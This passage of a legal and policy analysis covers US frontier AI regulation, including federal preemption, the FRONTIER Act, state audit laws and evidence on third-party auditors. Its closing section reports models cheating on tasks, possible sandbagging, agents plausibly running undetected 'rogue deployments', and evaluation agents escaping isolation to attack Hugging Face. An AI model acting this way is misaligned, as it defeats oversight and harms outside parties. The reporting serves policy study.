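The case could still resume in a different form, because xAI may amend its complaint and has 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules to ask for an injunction. Colorado scheduled a hearing on the proposed rules for October 26 (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*), and the new law takes effect on January 1, 2027. If Colorado adopted the rules on December 15, xAI would have until January 12 to file, so the law could be in effect for weeks or months before the state could enforce it.

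### No federal suit over the frontier laws

By early December 2026, the federal government had apparently not sued over California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315. In late November, Broadband Breakfast was still asking whether the task force or the FTC's theory would lead to a court ruling before Congress passed a statute.

The administration has not explained why. One likely reason is that these laws are harder to challenge in court than Colorado's was. They don't exempt diversity programs, so the equal protection argument is unavailable. The large developers that would benefit most from a lawsuit have not all opposed the laws, and Anthropic supported California's. The companies could also bring the remaining arguments, about interstate commerce and compelled speech, themselves.

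Waiting to sue makes an emergency order harder to get. In July 2026, xAI sued over a Minnesota law against AI tools that create fake nude images, only days before the law took effect. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the judge refused to block the law mainly because xAI had waited about three months after it passed, and because xAI had not shown irreparable harm. California's frontier law has been in force since January 2026, so a challenger would have to explain an even longer delay. It could still win after a full hearing.

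### Voluntary reviews and the White House accord

In early June 2026, President Trump signed a second executive order, which asks frontier developers to submit new models for federal review up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners". It also directs federal agencies to develop a classified process for testing the models. Lau and colleagues say the order goes further than any earlier federal intervention in the AI industry, even though participation is voluntary.

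A voluntary federal review does not conflict with state law, because a developer can submit its model to federal testers and still comply with every state requirement, such as opening its records to an Illinois auditor. The review also does not occupy a regulatory field, because a company can decline it without breaking any rule.

A developer's best argument would be that the federal government deliberately chose a voluntary approach, and that a mandatory state audit is an obstacle to it. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000). Federal regulators had let carmakers choose among airbags and other restraints so they could try different designs, and the Court barred a lawsuit claiming that Honda should have installed an airbag. But the regulators had given carmakers that choice in a binding safety regulation, which Congress had authorized them to write.

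*Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002) is closer to the situation in AI. The Coast Guard had studied whether to require guards on boat propellers and decided not to. After a propeller killed a woman who had fallen from a boat, her husband sued the engine's manufacturer under Illinois law for not fitting a guard. The Court unanimously let the lawsuit proceed, because the Coast Guard's decision did not forbid states to require guards themselves.

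The same reasoning applies to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on September 29, 2026. The Associated Press (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, describes it as a voluntary commitment, covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is not a statute or a regulation. It also differs from the agreements in *Garamendi* because the other signatories are companies, not foreign governments.

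The accord may even help the states, because a company that has publicly agreed to an external auditor will find it harder to persuade a judge that Illinois's audit is an excessive burden. If the company also writes that commitment into its published safety framework, SB 53 makes it enforceable.

A federal contract can displace more state law than a pledge can. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a manufacturer was not liable under state law for the design of a military helicopter if the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the helicopter met them, and the company had warned the government of dangers it knew about. A developer that built a model to the Pentagon's specifications could make a similar argument against a state rule demanding a different design. The argument would cover only that model, and only where the federal and state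 requirements conflicted, so it would not excuse the developer from an audit of its public chatbot.

States can also choose to give voluntary federal programs some legal effect. Illinois lets developers comply through a federal standard, but only if that standard includes an independent audit like the state's own. The June order would probably not qualify, because its review is done by federal officials. The accord does call for an external auditor, but before Illinois could accept it, it would need to become formal federal guidance and add incident reporting and much more detail about the audit.

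## What Congress could do, and the bills before it

Congress can displace state frontier AI laws in a way that the President and his agencies cannot, because its power over interstate commerce covers the training and sale of frontier models. It normally does this with an express preemption clause, which names the kinds of state law the statute displaces. The clause can set a federal floor, which displaces only weaker state rules, or a federal ceiling, which displaces stricter ones too.

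### What the sports betting case forbids

Congress still has to be careful about how it writes such a clause. A 1992 federal law made it unlawful for most states to "authorize" sports betting. New Jersey later repealed its ban on sports bets at casinos and racetracks, and the sports leagues sued. The Supreme Court sided with New Jersey in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018). Justice Alito wrote that Congress may regulate people and companies but may not order a state legislature to pass or refrain from passing a law.

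The leagues had argued that the 1992 statute was ordinary preemption. Alito answered that a preemption provision must rest on one of Congress's listed powers and must be "best read as one that regulates private actors". This provision gave private parties no rights or duties and only limited what states could put in their own laws.

A bare moratorium on state AI laws would raise the same question. Suppose Congress wrote that no state may regulate AI models for ten years, and imposed no duties on developers. A state would argue that this is an order to its legislature. The federal government would cite the Airline Deregulation Act in response, since it is also worded as a ban on state laws. Alito treated that statute as valid preemption because it gives airlines a federal right to set their own prices, routes and services, subject only to federal rules. A court could read the moratorium as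 giving developers a similar right.

The federal government would probably win a *Murphy* challenge to a moratorium. Since 1998 Congress has restricted state taxes on internet access without taxing it federally, and those restrictions remain in force. The states' best reply is that airlines still had to follow some federal rules after deregulation, while a moratorium would leave developers with almost none. Congress could remove most of the doubt by expressly giving developers a right, such as the right to train a model without a state's consent, or by giving them federal duties in exchange. *Murphy* therefore limits the wording of a preemption clause much more than Congress's power to enact one.

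Under the same principle, Congress can't make state officials run a federal program. The FRONTIER Act avoids that problem by letting state attorneys general choose whether to receive developers' reports and enforce the federal duties.

### From a moratorium to a compromise

In May 2025, the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws that regulate AI models and systems. The bill imposed no safety duties on developers in exchange. Senate Republicans tried to turn the ban into a condition for receiving broadband money, but on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, as Broadband Breakfast reports.

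That November, President Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (Jung 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). House Republican leaders tried to add preemption to the annual defense bill, which often attracts unrelated provisions because Congress almost always passes it. They gave up in early December, and Trump signed his executive order days later. On March 20, 2026, the White House sent Congress a legislative framework that again asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The framework had no legal effect on the states.

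The next proposal offered the states' defenders federally required audits in exchange for limits on state law. On June 4, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that had trained the most powerful models would have had to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors to check every six months that they were following them. States would have lost the power to regulate how companies build models. Both the audits and the freeze on state laws would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

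*Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) explains that the freeze applied to state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. People disagreed about what that covered. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would not override laws like Illinois's. But *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Trahan's office said it would federalize the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Her office also named two California laws that have little to do with catastrophes: the training-data law AB 2013 and parts of SB 942, which concerns watermarks on AI-generated content.

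The reaction was mostly about preemption. Groups including Public Citizen and the AFL-CIO criticized it, while two technology trade associations supported the draft. On June 16, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing the freeze. They warned that technology companies would use it to challenge many kinds of state measures in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, thought the draft's safety provisions were the best yet proposed at the federal level, but that its preemption was broad enough to make the whole bill harmful as written.

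### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks revising the frontier provisions and introduced them on July 23 as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists two more sponsors from each party. Bullock changed his verdict after the revisions, calling the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced" in *What They're Saying*, a collection of supporters' comments from Trahan's office. Others were more reserved, including Americans for Responsible Innovation, which published *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

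The text introduced in the U.S. House divides developers into three tiers. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers above it in this table. The money thresholds apply to the combined total for a company and its affiliates over the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Threshold | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Transparency report for each new model; critical incidents reported within 72 hours |
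| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Published framework, annual compliance audit, quarterly summaries of internal-use risk, registration |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Continuing adequacy assessment by a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) |

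These thresholds would cover different companies from the state laws, which set theirs at revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A start-up that had $60 million in revenue over three years while spending $1.5 billion on AI would need a federal audit but not an Illinois one. The reverse would be true of a retailer that had $20 billion in annual revenue and had spent $300 million on its only frontier model.

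A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the thresholds but not lower them. If better methods let a company build an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computing power, the Under Secretary could not bring that company under the act.

#### The audit and the assessment

The annual audit closely resembles Illinois's, but the auditor would have access to staff and computer systems as well as documents. A developer that redacted the published report would have to send the Under Secretary a full copy. The Under Secretary would also set minimum requirements for frameworks, so developers would have less freedom to make promises too vague to test.

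An applicant for an IVO license would submit a plan describing its tests, measurements and methods, how it would recommend fixes, and how it would check that developers made them. The Under Secretary could license the applicant only after finding that it was independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan was adequate.

The bill gives no figures for weighing a model's benefits against its catastrophic risk and doesn't specify whether benefits to the developer's shareholders count. Each IVO would have to propose a method, and the Under Secretary could settle much of what the standard means in practice through decisions on licenses.

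The Under Secretary would have to revoke a license if the IVO had misled the government about its plan, seriously departed from that plan, lost its independence, broken its duties under the act or let its methods become obsolete. An IVO could also lose its license if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it showed that it had spotted the problem and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer failed to carry out. This risk gives an IVO a good reason not to be lenient toward a client. It may also be a reason to recommend more fixes than the IVO thinks necessary, because an extra recommendation has little downside for the IVO and could later save its license.

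The bill would make a licensed IVO immune from claims under federal or state law over a catastrophe involving a model it assessed. The only exception is a federal claim for death or serious physical injury caused by the IVO's willful misconduct, which the plaintiff would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Suppose a model the IVO assessed helps criminals shut down a power grid, causing $3 billion in damage but no injuries. The businesses that lost money could not sue the IVO, even if it had deliberately ignored the danger. They could still sue the developer under ordinary state law.

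Some protection is probably necessary, because a firm with $50 million in annual income could not survive a single claim of that size, and few people would start such a firm without protection. But the bill protects careless and careful IVOs alike, so disciplining the careless ones would depend heavily on the Under Secretary's willingness to revoke licenses. The immunity would also override state negligence law, although it appears in the part of the bill on verification rather than the part on preemption.

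#### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model under a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgment, with or without an IVO's 72-hour referral. The developer would normally get a chance to respond and fix the problem before the suspension, unless the danger was too urgent.

A developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to hold it and decide. If both used all their time, the decision would come on day 40, leaving the Secretary five days to issue a final order before the provisional order lapsed. After that, the Secretary could issue another provisional order only on materially different facts.

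A developer could ask a court to lift a provisional order only if it claimed that the law itself, or the Secretary's authority under it, was unconstitutional. It could challenge a final order in the federal trial court in Washington, D.C. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a willful violation could bring up to ten years in prison. The order would normally also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs.

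No other federal official, including the President, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure. That would prevent the administration from using export controls that way, as some people suspected it of doing in June. This limit does not mention state officials, which matters for whether a state could ban an unsafe release.

### Section 9 and the four requirements

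Section 9 contains the July bill's preemption clause. It bars states and cities from adopting or enforcing any requirement that imposes "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three subject areas:

- **Risk transparency**, meaning what developers disclose about their policies, testing and models in connection with catastrophic risk.
- **Third-party auditing and verification**, meaning any assessment by someone other than the developer of how it handles catastrophic risk, or of whether it complies with rules on that risk.
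- **Incident reporting**, meaning reports to government about events such as stolen weights, loss of control or a failed safeguard.

The bill preserves four kinds of state law: general laws that do not target AI developers, rules for people and businesses that use or deploy AI, laws protecting minors, and rules for the state government's own use and purchase of AI. The exception for rules on using or deploying AI applies only if the state imposes no substantive obligations on developers over how they develop, train, evaluate or release a model.

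| State requirement | Position under the July text |
|---|---|
| Disclosure duty | Barred if the disclosure concerns catastrophic risk |
| Compliance audit | Barred |
| Adequacy assessment | Barred |
| Approval requirement | Barred if it rests on an outside judgment about catastrophic risk |

A state might argue that it could still require approval from its own agency, because the auditing provision concerns checks by a "person" other than the developer, and courts often assume that "person" excludes governments. The argument is weak here because the transparency provision refers to disclosure "to any State, member of the public, or other person", which treats a state as a kind of person. The auditing provision also expressly covers registration and "other approval" as a condition of training or release.

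The clause is much narrower than the June draft's. California's AB 2013 would probably survive, because a summary of training data usually has little to do with catastrophic risk. California's two laws about auditors would also largely survive, because AB 1405 puts duties on auditors, not developers, and SB 813 doesn't require developers to do anything. State protections for whistleblowers fall outside the list too, because an employee who reports a danger is not making a disclosure on the developer's behalf.

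#### Does it displace laws already in force?

The word "new" could refer to obligations that states impose after Congress acts, in which case the three frontier laws would survive and only later ones would be preempted. It could instead refer to obligations that go beyond federal law. California could then enforce a duty identical to a federal one, but not an additional one.

Developers would point out that the clause bars states from enforcing such laws as well as adopting them, which suggests that Congress had existing laws in mind. A state could reply that "enforce" also makes sense for laws passed later. The sponsors' summary, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, is much clearer than the bill's text. It describes the clause as aimed at closely related state laws and names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples. A judge might consider the summary but would not have to follow it.

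Illinois's audit requirement would be especially hard to classify if Congress passed the bill in 2027, because the statute would already exist but no company would yet have had to hire an auditor. A developer could call the audit a new obligation, and Illinois could answer that the legislature created it in 2026. Congress could prevent this dispute by removing "new" from the bill or setting a cutoff date.

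#### A direct ban on unsafe releases

In 2025 New York's legislature passed, and later dropped, a rule that would have barred developers from releasing a frontier model that creates an unreasonable risk of mass casualties. If Illinois enacted the same rule, it would seem to fall outside all three subject areas, because it would not require developers to publish anything, hire anyone or report anything.

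A developer would argue that the exception for laws on deployment excludes rules about release. But that only limits the exception, which Illinois would not need if the preemption clause did not cover its ban. The developer's better argument is implied preemption. The bill gives the Secretary of Commerce a detailed procedure for stopping dangerous models, and a state court that reached the opposite conclusion might frustrate that procedure. The Supreme Court held in *Geier v. American Honda*, the airbag case, that an express preemption clause does not rule out implied preemption.

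Illinois could respond that Congress made the emergency procedure exclusive only for federal officials and could easily have added the states. Illinois has the better textual argument, but the outcome would be uncertain. If it won, the July bill would have barred Illinois from requiring a yearly audit but left it free to prohibit the release. The state would still face limits on enforcement, because Section 9 covers a state "order" as well as a statute. A developer could therefore object if a court ordered it to hire an outside safety monitor as a remedy.

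#### More companies protected than regulated

The bill's duties apply only to companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations, but Section 9 protects anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model of any size. A small company that trained a specialized biology model with a hundredth as many operations would have no duty under the bill to tell the federal government if thieves copied the model's weights, and a state could not require the company to tell the state.

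It is less clear whether a state could require audits of that company, because the bill has a drafting problem. The auditing provision covers "catastrophic risks" from any AI model, but the bill defines catastrophic risk as a risk from a frontier model. A state could argue that the biology model cannot pose a "catastrophic risk" as defined, and that Section 9 therefore leaves the state free to require an audit of it. The company would say that this reading makes the reference to any AI model pointless.

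Under this definition, Section 9 would still stop Illinois from auditing the retailer in the earlier example, because the retailer has trained a frontier model. The retailer also spends too little on AI to need a federal audit, so nobody would audit it.

#### A gap before federal duties begin

The bill does not set a later date for Section 9, so it would take effect as soon as the President signed the bill. Most of the federal duties would start later. If the President signed it on March 1, 2027, the main dates would be:

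| Date | What would happen |
|---|---|
| March 1, 2027 | States lose power over the three subject areas |
| August 28, 2027 | Deadline for federal rules on frameworks and IVO licenses, and for a system to receive incident reports |
| March 1, 2028 | Large developers must have a framework and hire an auditor |
| One year after the first IVO with capacity gets a license | Very large developers must hire an IVO |

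California has required large developers to publish frameworks since January 2026. If Section 9 covers existing laws, developers could stop following that requirement a year before the federal one began. The gap could last longer for adequacy assessments, because the bill sets a deadline for writing the licensing rules but none for licensing the first IVO. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which supports the bill, asked Congress not to preempt state laws until their federal replacements were ready. Congress could do this by adding one sentence to the bill that delays Section 9.

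#### The missing three-year limit

The July bill also dropped the June draft's expiry date, so it would have lasted until Congress repealed it. The state legislator Doug Fiefia was still criticizing a three-year freeze on December 1, when he told a panel audience that "Three years is a lifetime in AI", as Keith reports. The July bill would have taken away states' power over fewer subjects than the June draft, but with no end date. States would also have lost bargaining power, because an expiry date would have forced the developers who benefit from preemption to return to Congress to keep it.

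### Trahan's change to a floor

Trahan's revision would remove much of this difficulty. According to Broadband Breakfast, her November summary calls for "floor preemption", which would leave in place state laws that protect people more than the federal act does. Politico reported that she also planned to broaden incident reporting and to add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement, as Lau and colleagues note.

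It may be hard to tell which law is more protective, as Illinois's audit shows. This table compares that audit with the one in the July bill because Trahan had released only a summary of her revision by late November.

| Feature | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act, July text | More protective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | More than $500 million in revenue last year | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Depends on the company |
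| What the auditor checks | The framework and several other duties | The framework | Illinois |
| Access | Materials | Materials, staff and systems | Federal |
| Full report for officials | Normally redacted | Unredacted copy to the Under Secretary | Federal |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million per violation per day | Federal, if a violation lasts |

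If a court compared the two laws as a whole, it might decide that Illinois's was weaker and displace it. The state would then lose its wider audit, and the retailer would face no audit at all. If the court compared them provision by provision, Illinois could keep its broader scope and coverage while federal law supplied the better access. A developer covered by both laws would probably hire one auditor to meet all the requirements. Comparing provisions seems closer to what people usually mean by a floor, but companies would have to work out which law governed each part of the audit.

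Other federal floors have handled the problem in several ways. Minimum wages are easy to compare because each is a number. The federal health privacy rules preserve "more stringent" state laws and define the phrase by listing specific ways a state law can protect patients better. For car emissions, California must show the Environmental Protection Agency that its standards are at least as protective as federal standards "in the aggregate". A federal official therefore decides, and the decision can change with the administration. The agency refused to approve California's greenhouse gas standards for cars in 2008 and approved them in 2009, after a new President took office.

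Frontier AI would need something closer to the health privacy approach, with a list of features to compare. Even then, stricter rules do not always protect people better. A state might require developers to publish every failed test of whether a model helps with biological weapons. The public would learn more, but an attacker could also learn which model to use. The act would have to define "more protective" as either more disclosure or less danger, and specify who decides when the two conflict.

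States can reduce the problem themselves by accepting a federal audit in place of their own. The FRONTIER Act's audit would have a good chance of qualifying in Illinois because its wording closely follows the state's. Under a federal ceiling, this option would serve no purpose because developers would no longer have an Illinois audit duty to satisfy.

A federal floor could also help states defend their laws against challenges based on interstate commerce. Congress can authorize state laws that would otherwise violate the dormant Commerce Clause, as it did for state insurance regulation in 1945. The Supreme Court requires such authorization to be unmistakably clear, so a clause that only spares stronger state laws from preemption might not be enough. To protect those laws from developers' lawsuits on this ground, Trahan could add a sentence to her bill saying that states may apply them to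 development in other states. That sentence could not remove free-speech or due process objections.

### Federal testing and approval before release

Several members of Congress want the federal government to go beyond audits. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would create a testing program at the Department of Energy. Developers could not release a covered model without taking part, and violators would face penalties of at least $1 million a day. Developers would have to submit to testing but would not have to pass, so this is not quite an approval requirement. Senator Marsha Blackburn's much larger discussion draft of March 2026 included a similar program and a provision preempting state rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

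More recent bills go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act as a full licensing system, in which a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

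SAFE would also let a federal testing office limit how quickly a developer's models gain new capabilities and require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. They think the bill's biggest weakness is that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. That delay would matter less to the states than the one in the July FRONTIER Act, because neither SAFE nor MONITOR would preempt stronger state laws. Illinois's audits could continue while the federal government prepared its own system.

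The most restrictive proposal comes from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, their bills would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and pause advanced AI development until the department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. The House version would cover systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual threshold. Developers could not get approval during the pause, however safe their models were.

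A federal approval law would avoid the states' Commerce Clause problem, but it would not avoid the constitutional limits on prior restraints and private vetoes. MONITOR and the revised FRONTIER Act rely on IVOs for testing, but Hashim and colleagues describe the government as the one with power to block a model.

### The new Congress

Obernolte told a conference in September that he hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote in December, according to Saxena. The elections then gave Democrats control of the next Congress. Lau and colleagues put their majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. Bills that have not passed expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so Trahan would have to reintroduce hers.

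Democrats could then pass a floor in the House without any Republican votes. In the Senate, they would need at least four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, including about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

Changing the bill to a floor makes those votes harder to find. The June draft combined a single national rule for developers with federal audits, and Trahan's revision keeps the audits but drops the single rule. Matt Schruers, who leads a trade group, said at the December panel that the industry's real concern was a harmonized national approach. Under a floor, companies would still have to follow Illinois's rules too. Trahan has said she is still talking to Obernolte, but he has not joined the new bill. SAFE has one Republican backer, Maloy.

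The President might accept an audit requirement more readily than a licensing system. His June executive order ruled out mandatory licensing before release, according to The Standard, but he signed the September accord in which six companies promised to use external auditors. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire such auditors. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Saxena's audience that both large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure and third-party auditing.

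Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes openings for a bipartisan law but calls its scope and timing uncertain under divided government. States may act first, since Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November and Fiefia plans to reintroduce his frontier bill in Utah. If Congress does not act before January 2028, Illinois developers will start hiring auditors, and a later federal ceiling on state rules would have to shut down a state audit system already in operation.

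## Whether outside checks work

A state that defends an audit law in court may need evidence that audits do some good. Courts consider a law's benefits under both *Pike* and intermediate scrutiny, and in the climate case the Ninth Circuit credited studies of mandatory emissions reporting. No such study of mandatory frontier AI audits can exist yet, because the first audits are more than a year away. The evidence so far comes from other industries and from checks that AI developers have accepted voluntarily.

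The voluntary checks could help either side. A developer that already allows outside checks can argue that a mandate would add cost but little safety. The state can answer that the developer chose the checkers, decided what they could see, and could end the arrangement at any time.

### The case for licensed private verifiers

The usual argument for private verifiers is that governments lack the technical skill to do the work themselves. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, accept this, but they also distrust the usual remedy, which is to let industry bodies write the technical standards. Many of the choices involve values, such as how much risk to accept in return for faster innovation, and voters cannot remove a standards committee. (Clark works at Anthropic, so he has a stake in the outcome.)

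Under their proposal, the government sets the result it wants, for instance a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions at banks. It licenses private regulators that can show they achieve that result, and it requires every bank to hire one. These regulators compete for clients, which gives them a reason to invest in better tools, such as software that samples a bank's transactions automatically.

Competition for clients could also reward private regulators for leniency. In an earlier version of the proposal, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), Clark and Hadfield answered that these regulators would not compete on how well they achieved public goals, because the government would hold them to the outcomes it set.

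Judging verifiers by their results works if the government can measure those results. It can count fraudulent transactions, but a catastrophe may never happen even under a careless verifier. Suppose one verifier's clients have a 1 percent chance of a disaster each year and another's have a 2 percent chance. After five years, the first verifier has about a 95 percent chance of having had no disaster, and the second about 90 percent, so the government could hardly tell them apart by results. It could look at smaller failures, such as stolen weights or safeguards that broke down in use. Otherwise it would have to judge the verifiers' methods, which takes the expertise it lacked in the first place. Hadfield and Clark concede that regulatory markets will not work in all circumstances, and catastrophic risk looks like one of the harder cases.

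The nonprofit Fathom promotes the IVO model that California and the FRONTIER Act adopted. It argues that legislation moves too slowly to specify tests, since a list written in 2024 would be of little use for judging a model released in 2026. It wants a statute to set one public standard and leave the testing methods to competing verifiers, who would lose their licenses if their work proved unreliable in practice. Fathom says that philanthropists fund it and that it takes no corporate donations. It supported the FRONTIER Act but asked for stronger tools to make companies close gaps early, before a catastrophe is imminent. Without such tools, a company can leave a real problem unfixed after a verifier finds it.

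### What an auditor can see

An auditor's conclusion depends heavily on how much access the auditor has. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" that indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. The costs in the table are the paper's rough estimates.

| Level | Typical access | What the auditor can find | What the auditor can miss | Cost |
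|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of a model through its ordinary interface, plus some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in documents | Any intentional concealment; gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2: moderate | Months; some access to model internals, samples of training logs, decision records, staff interviews | Negligence; selective use of favorable test results | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
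| 3: high | Years; full access to all models, with authority to examine anything | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Continuous; hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

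Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought auditors could already work at level 1 and might reach level 2 by the middle of the year. They considered levels 3 and 4 infeasible for now.

These prices bear on the burden that courts weigh under *Pike*. A $1 million audit would cost the smallest company that Illinois covers 0.2 percent of its annual revenue.

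Illinois's audit doesn't exactly match any of the levels. The auditor reads internal records but may have no right to test the model. They could catch a company that skipped a promised test, which a level 1 auditor might miss, but would have trouble discovering that a test was too easy.

Brundage and colleagues also warn of "abstraction errors," in which an auditor draws a wrong conclusion about a company from a correct finding about the thing examined. For example, an auditor might correctly report that a public chatbot has strong safeguards while the company's engineers use a more capable version without them. A law that covers only released products makes this mistake more likely. The three state frontier laws reduce it by also requiring large developers to address the risks of internal use.

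### The Gujarat experiment

The best field evidence on auditors' incentives comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to submit an annual environmental audit. The plant picks and pays the auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution and reports to the state's pollution control board. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the board for two years to test what would happen if plants could not choose their auditors (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

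They took all 473 eligible plants in two heavily polluted regions and put half of them, chosen at random, under a new system with four changes:

1. Each plant had to use an auditor assigned to it at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover proper measurements and a modest profit.
3. An independent technical agency made unannounced visits to repeat a random sample of the auditors' readings. Each reading had a 20 percent chance of a repeat.
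4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate.

The other plants went on hiring their own auditors. The researchers had the same agency repeat readings at a sample of those plants and found that 29 percent of the audits had falsely reported pollution as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings sat just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Audits often sold for less than the cost of taking the measurements, which suggests that some auditors never took them.

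Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Auditors who worked for plants in both groups reported more truthfully under the new rules, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest people. Average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the drop coming from the dirtiest plants. Those plants had the most to lose from an accurate report, because the board reserved its harshest penalties for them.

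Gujarat's ordinary system had rules that looked respectable, and Illinois has none of them. Auditors in Gujarat needed recertification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports.

Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other sectors. They also introduced all four changes together, so they cannot tell from the experiment how much each contributed. The biggest difference from AI is that pollution is easy to measure twice, because a second team can sample the same chimney and compare the numbers. A second team could likewise check who has access to a model's weights, or rerun a test of whether the model helps with biological weapons, but it could not check in the same way whether a company's head of safety has real authority.

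Random assignment is also more straightforward with hundreds of plants than in AI, where a state might have only a handful of frontier developers and three or four qualified auditors. But even a random draw among three auditors would stop a developer from shopping for a lenient one.

In court, this evidence would most help a state that assigned the auditors and paid them from a common fund. Illinois lets developers choose and pay their auditors, as the plants in the control group did, so a developer could cite the same experiment against Illinois. Illinois's best answer is that its auditors must disclose their names, methods and conflicts of interest in a public report, which gives them a reputation to protect. That is a reasonable hope, but credit rating agencies also publish judgments under their own names, and Duflo and colleagues note that biased reporting appears to be a key problem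 among them.

### What outside evaluators found

At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators of frontier models had no more access than ordinary customers, according to Brundage and colleagues. One exception was METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could escape human control.

METR's access grew quickly. When it tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before release in August 2025, it could review the model's written reasoning as well as its answers. In its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR describes many cases in which the model cheated on tasks, but judges it unlikely that the model was deliberately underperforming. METR based its confidence partly on OpenAI's answers to a checklist, so it still had to trust the company. When METR reviewed a pilot risk report from Anthropic that autumn, it received unredacted internal documents and written answers, and interviewed key employees.

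Evaluators with this kind of access have contradicted the companies. In February 2026 Anthropic published a report that covered the risks of using AI to automate its own research. METR (2026) reviewed that part and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its models, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions.

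METR then studied Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The companies gave it access to non-public information and more editorial independence than earlier evaluators had. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents running without human knowledge) but could not have made them very hard to shut down, though it expected this to change within months. Customers could not have reached these conclusions by testing a public chatbot.

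After an accident, outsiders also helped establish what had happened. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's investigation that August found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. METR's president later described this incident and similar ones elsewhere in the industry to a Senate subcommittee. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026) argues that policymakers need reliable information about what people have observed AI systems doing.

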